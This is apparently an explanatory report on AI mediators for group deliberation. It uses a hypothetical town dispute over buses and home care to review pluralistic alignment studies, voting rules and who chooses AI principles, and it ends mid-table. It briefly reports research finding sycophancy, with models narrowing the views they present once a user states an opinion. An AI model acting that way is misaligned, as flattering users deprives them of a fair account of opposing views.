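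The main weakness of this approach is that people can agree on a word before they agree on what it requires, as the Belmont commissioners did. The shopkeeper might take "a hearing" to mean a telephone call, and the care worker a right to refuse. The overlap can also be narrower than it looks. Johnson and colleagues point out that critics accuse even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of favouring Western liberal values.

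Rawls also counted only reasonable outlooks, whose followers are willing to offer others fair terms, so someone has to judge which outlooks qualify. He designed the idea for constitutions and basic justice, where a few broad principles can settle a lot. They may settle less when the question is as specific as whether to run a bus after six.

### Reporting disagreement

A mediator could also describe the disagreement without trying to resolve it, but it would first have to detect that values conflict. The peacebuilding institute IFIT (2026) proposes a four-point scale for this ability. A model scores zero if it responds as though someone had just got the facts wrong, and three if it names the conflict, puts it in context and takes it into account in its answer. A mediator at zero would answer the shopkeeper's worry about rising care costs with corrected figures, even if the real dispute was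 over how much taxpayers owe to strangers.

The most developed example is KITA AI, a system for policymakers that Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, designed around needs that UN stakeholders had expressed. Its designers treat a failure to converge as a result that the system should explain. It works in three stages:

- A language model proposes a cast of stakeholders, each with a demographic profile and a value system, or the user supplies them.
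- These AI characters debate the policy under formal rules. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and it stands if nobody answers it. The system records the moves as a graph of arguments, which shows whether any proposal has survived the objections to it.
- One or more report modules then assess each proposal by different standards, such as a philosophical tradition or the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

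If the town used KITA AI, the council might learn that the proposals to keep the evening buses and to fund ten more care places both survived. It might also learn the reasons for each proposal and how each performed under several standards. Since the council makes the decision, an explained disagreement could be more useful to it than a vague agreement.

But the characters who disagree in KITA AI are not residents. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that its outputs carry the biases of the underlying models and that nobody should regard them as a consultation with the population. They also warn that later stages cannot recover a voice missing from the original cast. They describe a way to replay past policy debates using only web pages from before each debate ended, but report no results from it.

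The same approach seems more promising with real people's opinions. Enríquez and colleagues prefer AI that discovers consensus among positions people have written to AI that generates a consensus statement. Reporting disagreement accurately may also reduce it. In a study they cite, accurate information about the spread of opinion increased agreement between supporters of different parties, apparently because participants had misjudged what the other side thought.

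*Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026), a study of how people on decentralised social media judge uses of generative AI, concludes that a community need not settle on one boundary for everyone. It adds that making people's boundaries visible will not resolve their disagreement but will give them something definite to discuss. If they still disagree, somebody has to decide, so Reber also asks whether participants have democratic means, such as a vote, to move on.

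### Different mediators for different communities

If no single set of principles suits everyone, a supplier could tune the mediator separately for each community. This is most attractive where communities run their own affairs. A students' union and a hospice run by a religious order could reasonably want different mediators, and neither would impose its choice on the other.

The five residents share one town and one transport budget. If each had a personally tuned mediator, each would in effect have an advocate, and someone would then have to mediate between the advocates. Tuning one for each neighbourhood has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because neighbours disagree too and the local majority would probably choose the settings.

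It can also be hard to check that the tuning has worked. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examines models meant to follow different organisations' decision policies. In one domain, the models' final outputs were about equally accurate, even though the models differed greatly in how closely they followed the intended decision process. A town that looked only at finished drafts might not find out which values its mediator was applying.

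### What tests of pluralistic models have found

Some of these approaches depend on abilities that language models may not have. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three kinds of pluralistic model, meaning a model that can represent diverse human values and perspectives:

- An Overton pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Asked about the bus, the model would set out every serious position.
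- A steerable model can faithfully adopt a viewpoint it is given. Told to put people with limited mobility first, it would apply that priority consistently.
- A distributional model gives each answer as often as a particular population does. If 60% of residents want to keep the evening buses, about 60% of its answers would say so.

A mediator that reports disagreement needs to cover every view, which can create a false balance between strong and weak positions. If it also reports how common each view is, it may need to match the views of a population, and someone has to choose that population. Separately tuned mediators need to represent a group's views, which can stereotype the group's members. These risks remain even when the models do this perfectly.

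*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how many viewpoints models cover when values conflict. The study recruited 1,208 people in the United States to answer 60 questions. Participants wrote their own views, voted on one another's, and rated how well answers from eight models represented them. The researchers grouped participants by viewpoint using the votes, and counted a viewpoint as covered if its group's average rating was at least four out of five. On average, a model covered 39% of viewpoints, and the eight models between them covered only 69%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and a mediator has an easier task because it has the residents' own words, but the result is still a reason not to let a model guess the missing views.

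The range of perspectives can narrow further when a participant states an opinion. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* that models covered fewer perspectives once a user had revealed a belief. They attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to please the user. A pensioner who begins a coaching session with "I can't manage without my bus" may therefore hear less of the case against her position than one who asks about the options.

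The evidence on steering is mixed. Developers usually train a language model on large amounts of text, then train it to follow instructions. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models adapt to new information in a prompt, such as examples of one person's opinions. Instruction training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and improved it in only 7. The models were fairly small. An alternative training method, which uses data that vary from person to person, usually restored the lost ability or improved on it. On health questions, however, *VITAL* (2025) found that simple prompting did better than a more elaborate system built for pluralism.

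How well a model matches a population's opinions depends on what it is asked to do. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 questions about economics from a large American survey. When instruction-trained models answered as members of political, religious or income groups, they exaggerated the differences between the groups about twofold. They generally did better when asked directly to estimate the percentages. The best estimator, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, misplaced about 14% of responses, compared with 27% for assuming that every answer is equally popular. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) draws a similar contrast between the information models have about a group's opinions and how they answer.

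This is a problem for debates between AI characters. The survey results may not carry over exactly to KITA AI, because its characters also have assigned value systems. But a system that exaggerates differences could report a conflict between pensioners and carers that real people in those groups would not recognise.

A good overall match can also hide serious errors. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case of two equal-sized groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose an option. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly estimates the overall share as 50%. In the bus example, a model could attribute the carers' views to the riders and the riders' views to the carers, and still get the town's total right.

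### Whether procedural principles are neutral

Because a model's picture of other people's values can be this unreliable, a designer might want to go back to thin procedural rules. Much of their appeal is that they seem neutral. The woman may believe that the duty to care for frail people is not open to bargaining. A rule that gives every participant's opinion equal weight doesn't contradict her, but it treats her belief as one preference among five, so the others can outvote it.

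Philosophers distinguish two kinds of neutrality. A rule is neutral in its effects if it helps no outlook more than another, and Rawls thought no set of political principles could achieve this. A rule is neutral in its justification if people can defend it without relying on one contested outlook. Giving each person equal weight may pass this easier test, although it depends on the assumption that people are equal, as majority rule does. A designer can therefore claim that many people have reason to accept the rules, but not that the rules are free of values.

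Procedural designs also differ in their aims. The AI helper for self-reflection must not try to make anyone's views less extreme, whereas the Habermas Machine's developers considered it good that groups became less divided.

Even a model that appears neutral can be misleading. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared viewpoint coverage in seven of their models with another study's ratings of political slant. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to look more slanted to people, with a correlation of -0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. Seven models are too few to generalize from, but they plausibly suggest that a model can seem neutral by giving a bland, centrist answer that leaves out minority views.

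### Mouffe's objection to consensus

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe rejects both the aim of consensus and the claim to neutrality. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999), she argues that every consensus is a temporary settlement that reflects the balance of power and excludes somebody. Presenting it as the outcome of reason hides the exclusion and makes it harder to challenge. She thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who accept each other's right to fight for their positions and share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what those words mean. She warns that a conflict with no democratic outlet may return in a more dangerous form.

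A mediator could produce what Mouffe fears. For example, all five residents could sign the statement "We believe our town should support both mobility and care." But it would let the council cut either service, and it hides the question of whether the shopkeeper should pay more tax so that the town can afford both. Mouffe's claim that every consensus excludes someone is hard to test, and the town needs a timetable whether or not she is right. Still, her argument gives the residents good reason to distrust a statement that nobody objects to.

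*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) examines the political values built into the Habermas Machine. Palomo Hernández worked from the developers' publications and did not observe the system in use. He mainly criticizes the design for treating agreement as necessary, so that a discussion ending in irreconcilable positions counts as a failure. He thinks the developers misread Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher they named the system after. In his reading, Habermas expects people to be open to agreement when they argue, but regards full consensus as unattainable and every outcome as open to challenge.

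He also objects that the participants work alone and in private, giving opinions and rating the machine's drafts without ever answering one another. A language model generated the questions from examples that the developers had written, and the developers removed questions they thought likely to provoke extreme or offensive comments. Palomo Hernández accepts that this last problem is not part of the tool itself, since participants could choose their own questions.

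Tessler and colleagues, several of whom built the Habermas Machine, reply to the general worry about consensus without naming him. They say that common ground can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and cite Mouffe in support of identifying differences that the group recognises as legitimate. The residents might agree that the waiting list is too long but disagree about whether bus riders should pay to shorten it. They could reasonably take up that question at their next meeting or put it to a vote. Tessler and colleagues also defend private participation, because people may speak more honestly when they do not have to please others. Participants reported almost never feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

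This is a good answer to the charge that a mediator must hide conflict, but a weaker one to the complaint about private participation, because people who submit honest opinions separately are still not exchanging reasons. It also describes what the system could do more than what it did in the experiments, where the statements took the form "We believe". The machine selects the draft it predicts participants will rank highest, so a frank account of the dispute over the bus might rank below the bland sentence about mobility and care. Tessler and colleagues worry that selecting for approval in large groups could produce short statements with little substance. A designer could guard against this by requiring every draft to name the main point on which the group still disagrees.

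## Deciding who chooses the principles

It would be easy to instruct a mediator to name the group's main disagreement in every draft, but harder to decide who has the right to add that rule, or to choose whether minority views get proportional space or a guaranteed minimum. If the town rents a mediator and keeps its default settings, the supplier has made that choice for the residents, and the five of them may never learn that there was a choice to make.

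### Five candidates

The developer has a practical claim to choose the principles because it knows best what the system can do, and only it can retrain the underlying model. It can also refuse uses that no customer should have, such as a mediator that secretly campaigns for one option. But nobody in the town elected the developer, it has shareholders to satisfy, and its choice about minority views would apply in every town that rents the product.

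Ethics experts may notice problems that an engineer would miss, which is a good reason to listen to them. But Estlund's distinction between experts and bosses applies to philosophers as much as to the care worker.

The council commissioned the discussion and will make the final decision about the bus, and its members can lose the next election over it. Nobody else who might choose the principles is accountable in that way. But the council has an interest in the result. If it needs to close a budget gap, it may prefer a mediator that opens every summary with the costs.

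The five participants can argue that they should choose the principles because the mediator is handling their words, and they are well placed to notice when it distorts them. But they can't consent on behalf of the hundred people at home. They also know which side they are on, so the three who want to keep the buses have a reason to favour proportional space, and the two who would rather fund care have a reason to favour a guaranteed minimum.

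A wider public would include the people at home. Most of its members would have less to gain from a particular rule, but they would also know very little about mediators. Someone would also have to define this public, since a commuter from the next town may depend on the bus without being a resident.

### Gabriel's argument for a fair procedure

Each candidate might hope to win by showing that its principles are the right ones. The philosopher Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, thinks this is the wrong contest. His subject is AI in general, and his argument has four steps:

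1. Every leading moral theory either has implications that seem badly wrong in some cases or leaves too much undecided, so it is unlikely that any of them contains the whole truth.
2. Even someone who had found the true theory could not expect to convince everyone else with evidence and argument, given the reasonable disagreement that Rawls described.
3. Anyone who built that theory into AI would therefore be imposing it on people who did not accept it, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination.
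4. Designers should therefore look for a fair way to choose principles, which people can accept while they go on disagreeing about morality.

Fairness is also a moral idea, and people disagree about it. Gabriel starts from the moral conviction that people are free and equal, and his argument has little to offer anyone who rejects it. Still, the remaining disagreement is smaller. The shopkeeper and the woman who cares for her father may never agree about what taxpayers owe to frail people, but they could easily agree that neither of them should set up the mediator alone.

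Gabriel considers three kinds of procedure. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, and his leading candidate is human rights. He is more doubtful about the existing codes of AI ethics. A review of 84 codes found that they converged on words such as "transparency" and "justice" but differed on what those words required. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented.

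The second asks what people would choose if they could not favour themselves. The third is democratic and relies on voting and public discussion. Gabriel thinks a vote can add to a good argument for a principle by showing that people have actually endorsed it, which helps make it binding on them. He says weaker forms of AI may not need such endorsement, while systems that make decisions on a national scale may. A mediator looks like a weaker form of AI when it serves five residents, but not when five hundred towns use it.

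He also wants the procedure to allow for the possibility that nearly everyone is wrong, as past societies were about serious injustices. This counts against simply polling people and building in the result.

### Choosing without knowing one's own position

Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They could not favour themselves because they would not know their place in that society or even their own moral beliefs. He predicted that they would protect whoever ended up worst off. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would choose whatever produced the most benefit overall.

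Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, tested a version of this idea with AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (2023). Across five online studies, they recruited 2,508 people and analysed the choices of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four in which everyone harvested trees from a separate field and earned a bonus for each tree. Some fields had many more trees than others. The other three players were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed they were playing with people.

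Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant that would add to the harvest. The assistant could collect trees for the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping the players with the richest fields. Some participants learned which field they had before they chose, and the others learned only afterwards.

| Study | People recruited | Design | Odds ratio for choosing to help the worst off, without knowledge of one's position |
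|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic task, with outcomes on a chart | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants moved a figure around a field in real time | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that the other players were programs | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect (p = 0.21) |

An odds ratio above 1 means that people who did not know their position were more likely to choose help for the worst off. For example, if half of the informed participants chose it, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of the uninformed did. The odds ratio of 9.3 comes from a small study and is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6. The two large studies give better estimates of the size of the effect.

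To test whether people would stand by their choice, the researchers gave each participant a new random position after the harvest and asked which principle they would want for another, hypothetical round. The revealing cases are people whose principle had helped them the first time but would now cost them money. In study 2, among those who had chosen to help the worst off, 66% of people who had chosen without knowing their position kept the principle, compared with 30% of those who had known it. Among those who had chosen to maximise the total, the figures were 29% and 33%. Studies 4 and 5 found no significant difference in how often people who had known their position and people who hadn't stood by their choices.

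Some of the gap between 66% and 30% probably reflects who was in each group. The informed participants in this comparison knew they had poor fields when they chose to help people with poor fields. Many may have chosen out of self-interest, and would naturally change their minds once they had a rich field. The result does show that choices last better when people make them without knowing which field they have, though not that the veil converted anyone to a principle. That durability is useful for anyone who wants rules that people will still support after their circumstances change.

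Weidinger and colleagues believe that the veil works by making people think about fairness. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants explained their choices after making them, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. Study 4 is also hard to explain this way, because participants still tended to help the worst off when they knew there was nobody to treat fairly.

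Study 5 may be the most relevant to a town. Its participants saw charts of what each principle would do, but no description in words, and the veil of ignorance had no clear effect. The study was small, so it may have missed a modest effect. Still, the phrase "most disadvantaged" may have contributed to the veil's effect in the other studies. If so, whoever words the options on a ballot about the mediator's principles will have some influence over the result.

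### From trees to a bus timetable

Everyone in the game could see who was worst off because the researchers had counted the trees, whereas the five residents would have to argue about who was worst off. The game also offered only two principles. Other experiments have found support for mixed ones, such as a guaranteed minimum for everyone and as much as possible beyond that.

Each participant chose alone and in private for the whole group, so the studies show how people choose, but not how a group with different choices can settle on one. Participants in the veil condition didn't know their position, but they kept their moral beliefs, which Rawls's veil would also have hidden. If the woman thinks care for the frail is a sacred duty, she will still think so when she doesn't know which field she has.

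The experiments do support one modest step, choosing the mediator's rules before anyone knows the topic. A resident who decides in January how mediators should treat minority views cannot tell whether she will be in the minority if she does not yet know whether the spring meeting will be about buses, parking or a new school. Her ignorance is real, and the town does not have to spend anything to create it. But it is incomplete, because someone whose opinions are always unpopular can guess that she will be in the minority again.

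### A constitution written by a thousand Americans

Other researchers have asked the public directly. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a joint project of the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project that used the public's answers to train a model. Anthropic already trained its models on a written list of principles, called a constitution, and the project replaced the company's list with one from the public.

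The researchers recruited 1,002 adults in the United States, a sample that matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but not necessarily in race. They left out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends. Participants used a version of Pol.is to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants could add their own after 30 votes. Participants cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements. The researchers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests they could not carry out through a constitution, such as that the AI should report illegal activity.

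*Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes an obvious objection to this process. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. But Huang and colleagues did not simply count votes. Software sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the estimated share of each group that agrees:

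score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The smaller group could block a principle that most people wanted. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has the support of about three-quarters of all participants but scores only 0.38. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups would need about 85% in each to reach it.

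This answers much of the objection, but it protects only a minority that the software detects as a group. The sixty people who receive home care might vote like everyone else except on care. A high cut-off also removes the questions on which people are split. If one group wanted guaranteed space for minority views and the other wanted strict proportion, neither rule would pass, and the mediator would still have to follow one.

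To see what difference the public's list made, the researchers trained two models that were identical except for their constitutions. The two lists shared about half of their concepts. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The model trained on it showed less bias in all nine social categories the researchers tested. It did about as well as the other model on tests of general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%).

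Its answers to political questions were slightly less like those of Americans of every political leaning, from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers suspect that it declined to give an opinion more often, because the public had asked for impartiality. This is encouraging for AI mediation, since it suggests that people can choose a system's principles without wanting it to repeat their opinions.

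Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well the model followed its constitution. They also gave it no rule for resolving conflicts between principles. This is a serious gap for a mediator, because if the list endorses both "reflect everyone's views" and "help those with least", the software determines the order of the group statement. Participants voted on one another's statements without discussing them, and the researchers recommend more time for deliberation when a developer adapts a model to a particular community.

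### Democratic Inputs and its assumptions

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, took a different route in 2023. Its Democratic Inputs programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to design and test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, read the company's call for proposals and the teams' reports, and heard from six of the teams. They found that most of the projects shared six assumptions:

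- Participation has to work for very large numbers of people.
- It should be about one general-purpose model.
- One format will suit every topic and community.
- Participants should produce abstract principles.
- They should reach a consensus on them.
- A representative sample should stand for the public.

The last assumption is a problem for the people who receive care at home. If the town has 30,000 inhabitants, a representative sample of 1,000 will include about two of the sixty people in this group. Inclusive AI instead recruited directly from groups that developers tend to overlook, including people with disabilities in the United States.

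Another team, Case Law for AI, questioned the need for abstract principles. It showed people a specific situation, such as a user asking what to do about a guest who won't leave, and asked them to choose between possible responses. It then changed the details and asked again. The town could do something similar with two drafts about the bus. Residents might choose the proportional draft when two of the five dissent and reject it when only one does. Those choices would guide the designer better than an agreement that the mediator should be "fair".

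Moats and Ganguly also ran a small, informal discussion with teachers in Kolkata, who tried using ChatGPT to write quizzes. The researchers expected complaints about Western examples, but one teacher worried that similar quizzes across the country would make the questions predictable. Moats and Ganguly argue that organisers should ask people what problems they foresee before asking for principles, and should let people conclude that they do not want AI at all. In a survey about how an AI mediator should behave, the pensioner cannot say that she would prefer a human chair.

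A single informal discussion cannot show that this approach produces better rules, and the critique doesn't claim that it does. The critique's strongest evidence is that several of the programme's own teams dropped one of the assumptions and still produced a workable method.

### Sending an AI agent instead

Involving large numbers of people remains difficult because few have time to discuss the rules of every system that affects them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that take part on people's behalf. Each agent interviews the person it represents, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. A separate AI system drafts the policy.

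In the main experiment, 746 people in the United States divided a budget among four priorities in AI safety, using three methods in random order: joining the discussion themselves, sending an agent, and being interviewed by a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. On a ten-point scale, they rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single system. In more detailed questionnaires, the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

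These figures are weaker evidence about public deliberation than they seem, because "joining in" meant arguing with four AI characters and no other humans. When the researchers asked people to compare agents with a discussion among humans, which nobody in the study had experienced, opinion split evenly.

Agents also raise a problem of justice. In 5,947 simulated discussions, an agent pulled the result closer to its person's wishes when it was instructed to write at length, cooperate less or make numerical demands. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence. A resident who is good at writing instructions, or who can pay for a better model, could have more say than a neighbour. In the main experiment, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

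When the agents drafted general statements, they agreed at the first opportunity every time, so the researchers switched to budgets to get some lasting disagreement. The quick agreement is consistent with Mouffe's critique of consensus, and a town should be wary of any set of principles that agents adopt so easily.

Agents may be more useful for reaching people than for replacing a meeting. An agent could telephone the sixty care recipients, ask what they would want from a mediator and present their objections to the group. These objections would come from real people, who could check what the agent had said, whereas the comments in Fulay and Roy's tool are invented. The recipients' answers would not amount to consent, because the recipients would have had no chance to hear the others' reasons and change their minds.

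### Who has the last word now

All these methods produce advice, and someone then decides whether to take it. Moats and Ganguly quote Marci Harris of the organisation Pop Vox, who thinks a non-binding exercise is merely "market research".

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible responses to difficult prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of an AI model that applied the Spec. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of them into proposed changes to the Spec, and after an internal review it adopted some, postponed some and rejected others. It did not show the final proposals to the participants. It said it was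 less likely to adopt changes to rules with more authority.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that staff from many departments approve the final text. The company says public feedback has led to many changes, but the public has no vote.

At Anthropic, *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is the "final authority" on the company's vision for its model Claude. Experts in fields including law, psychology and philosophy helped to write it, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Anthropic says that publishing the text lets people give useful feedback. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says the company also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Because this survey asked about people's hopes and went only to users, it gave the public much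 less say than the 2023 experiment, in which members of the public wrote the principles themselves.

Critics object more to how the principles are chosen than to their content. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* summarizes the document's position on who decides as "Anthropic decides", and argues that such a thorough text makes questions look settled that the public should still be debating. A Lawfare article points out that a constitution normally limits rulers to protect the people they rule, which is not the purpose of this one. Another leaves open whether outside reviewers will ever have real authority to amend it.

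The companies have a reasonable case for keeping a veto. OpenAI notes that people who judge one response at a time cannot see some risks, such as mass political manipulation. A developer should be able to refuse a rule that would allow this, even if a majority wanted it. But this argument does not justify giving the developer special authority to decide whether a group statement opens with the buses or the waiting list.

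Under OpenAI's design, a few hard rules bind everyone, but customers and users can override the many defaults within limits. The council could probably write its own rule on minority views into the mediator's instructions. So the developer's final say matters most where the council does not know that it has a choice.

### The regress

If the council puts the mediator's principles to a vote, it needs rules about who may vote, which options go on the ballot and how large a majority is enough. Residents may disagree about those rules too. The council could vote on the rules first, but that vote would also need rules, and so on without end. Gabriel accepts that his democratic procedure faces this regress.

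Every institution faces this regress, and most people accept elections whose rules they never voted on. The regress refutes only the view that a decision is illegitimate unless a fair vote has authorised every rule behind it. Legitimacy can have other sources. People may have good reason to accept a rule because it favours nobody in particular, or because they can change it later.

The most common reply is that the principles can be changed later. Gutmann and Thompson treat all principles as provisional, and a town could do the same with its mediator's rules. It would start with any defensible rule, see how it worked and revise it. But the first rule may influence the revision. If a rule of proportional space reduces a lone dissenter to half a clause in every statement, councillors who review those statements will see little sign that anyone is unhappy. Revision is therefore safer if it does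 not depend on the mediator's output. For example, the rules could expire after a year, or a small number of residents could have the right to demand a review.

Another reply is to select the people who choose the principles at random. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public with at least 100,000 signatures. The federal government would buy only models that followed one of the three. Later councils could keep, amend or replace the constitutions.

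A lottery deals well with one part of the regress, because no company or politician can pick members who will give the desired answer. Someone still has to decide who is eligible, draft the options and write the training material. In Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would compile that material, and a government centre would assess the submissions. They could have considerable influence if wording matters as much as the tree-harvesting studies suggest. The plan is only a sketch, and Frazier says the details need more analysis.

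The two replies are more convincing together. A panel chosen by lot is a fair way to set the first rules, and a fixed review date limits the damage if the panel chooses badly.

### More process, fewer principles

If the procedure matters this much, the town may not need a list of principles at all. In *More Process, Less Principles*, Palmer and Schwan argue for relying on such lists less. They write about medical institutions that buy AI and robots, and their main example is a nursing home considering robot carers. They argue that general lists of principles are ambiguous and unranked, and that people neglect whatever a list omits. None of the general lists includes caring, which is surely central to a decision about robots in a nursing home.

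In their alternative, a small committee of patients, nurses, doctors, administrators and others starts by collecting specific concerns, then surveys each of the main groups affected. The members discuss which values lie behind the concerns. A nurse's complaint about losing time with patients, for example, leads them to the value of caring. They then agree on a provisional ranking of the values, decide whether and how to use the technology, set measures of success, and meet regularly to check the results.

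The pensioner in the town might say that she doesn't want a machine to tidy up her words, because she wants to speak in her own voice. Neither beneficence nor justice directly covers that wish, so a designer who started from these two principles could easily miss it.

Palmer and Schwan offer an argument and a worked example, but no trial showing that such committees make better decisions. Their process also assumes certain principles, including that people affected by a technology should have a say in its use. They leave the final decision to medical staff and administrators, partly because medicine has established aims and codes that patients' preferences should not override. Residents who disagree about a bus have no shared professional code to rely on. The council could still make the final decision, but its authority to do so would come from having been elected.

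The four stages would also take too long to repeat before every meeting. A hospital may buy robots once in ten years, but a town might use a mediator every month. The town would need to carry conclusions over from one meeting to the next, and the obvious way is to write them down as principles. It would then have a short list after all, along with a record of who chose each item, what complaint prompted it and when it was next due for review.

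## Choosing the rule that combines participants' views

Even with a short list of principles and a review date, the mediator still needs an aggregation rule. A language model can write dozens of possible group statements in a few seconds, and the rule determines which one residents will see. It could be the one with the most total approval, the one that wins a majority vote, or the one whose strongest opponent objects least. The woman and the care worker are outnumbered three to two, so the choice of rule may decide whether the statement mentions home care at all.

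### How the Habermas Machine produces a group statement

The best-documented system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in 2024 in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works with groups of about five people, in six steps:

1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion in private.
2. A language model takes in all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. The developers had trained it on statements that earlier participants rated as high in quality.
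3. The preference predictor, a second and much smaller model, estimates how each participant would rank the 16 candidates. It bases the estimate on what that person wrote, and it learned the task from other people's real rankings.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election, and the winner becomes a draft. It repeats the process to get several drafts.
5. The participants rank the drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks the winner.
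6. Each participant writes a private critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to produce revised drafts in the same way, the participants rank those, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

One round takes about 15 minutes. In their later review of the system, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election increased participants' approval more than any other component.

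Both the simulated election and the real one use the Schulze method, which compares candidate statements two at a time. A statement wins if it would beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. Sometimes no statement does, because the majorities form a cycle. Suppose nine people prefer D to E by seven votes to two, E to F by six to three, and F to D by five to four. The Schulze method measures the strength of a chain of victories by the number of winning votes in its weakest victory. The chain from D through E to F has a strength of six votes, while F's direct win over D has only five, so D wins.

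The developers wanted a rule under which near-identical candidates don't split the vote. Suppose three candidates are rewordings of a promise to keep every bus, and the pensioner, the student and the shopkeeper each prefer a different version. If only first choices counted, each version would get one vote, and another draft would win with two if the other two residents ranked it first. The Schulze method avoids this because each of the three versions would beat that draft head-to-head by three votes to two.

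### Fairness before the count

A voting rule can only choose from the candidate statements it is given. If none of the 16 mentions that nobody has consulted the sixty people who receive care, the winner won't either. The Habermas Machine had no special mechanism to make its candidates diverse, and Tessler and colleagues say its developers only made sure that it did not propose exactly the same statement twice. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) say that designs like this one shift power from the organiser to the language model. Participants no longer have to choose from the organiser's list of options, but the model now writes the list, and outsiders cannot easily see how.

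The predictions also have to be fair. Tessler and colleagues compare an inaccurate predictor to a confusing ballot paper, which can make an election unjust even if officials count every vote correctly. They want the predictor to be both reasonably accurate and equally accurate for everyone. The care worker, who writes in non-standard English, is at risk of getting predictions that fail both standards. The pensioner may be too, because people over 65 were underrepresented in the developers' training sample.

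Average accuracy is weak evidence about either requirement. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, tested a similar predictor, built by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o each person's survey answers. When a person had rated two statements differently, the predictor ordered the two correctly 87.4% of the time. That is a good average, but it would be the same if the predictor were right 91% of the time for nine-tenths of people and 55% of the time, little better than a coin toss, for the rest.

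A bigger model may not solve the problem. The Habermas Machine's small predictor outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model of the time, because its developers had trained it on people's preferences among group statements. Newer models may have closed that gap, but a town would have to test them on residents like its own.

Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the system's predictions about them, or having the system ask a clarifying question when it is unsure. They also suggest including the system's uncertainty in the count instead of committing to a single guess. The participants' own rankings in step 5 partly check the predictions, but only for drafts that have already won a simulated election. If the system wrongly predicts that the care worker would dislike a statement, she may never see it.

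### Four rules and three winners

Suppose the mediator has three candidates for the five residents. Statement A would keep every bus. Statement B would end the evening service at eight and spend the savings on home care. Statement C says that the town should support both mobility and care. The predictor estimates how each resident would rate them out of ten:

| | A: keep every bus | B: stop the buses at eight | C: support both |
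|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioner | 9 | 7 | 5 |
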